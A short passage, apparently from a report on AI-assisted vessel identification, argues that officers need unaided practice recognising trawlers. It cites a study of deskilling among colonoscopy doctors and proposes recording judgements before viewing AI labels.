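The procedure also depends on officers who can still recognise a trawler without help. Ong and colleagues cite a study of doctors who regularly used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, their detection rate was six percentage points lower than before they started using it. Ong and colleagues therefore propose a minimum amount of unaided practice. Recording a judgement before seeing the label would provide some of that practice on every shift, and would let the headquarters see how accurate its officers are on their own.
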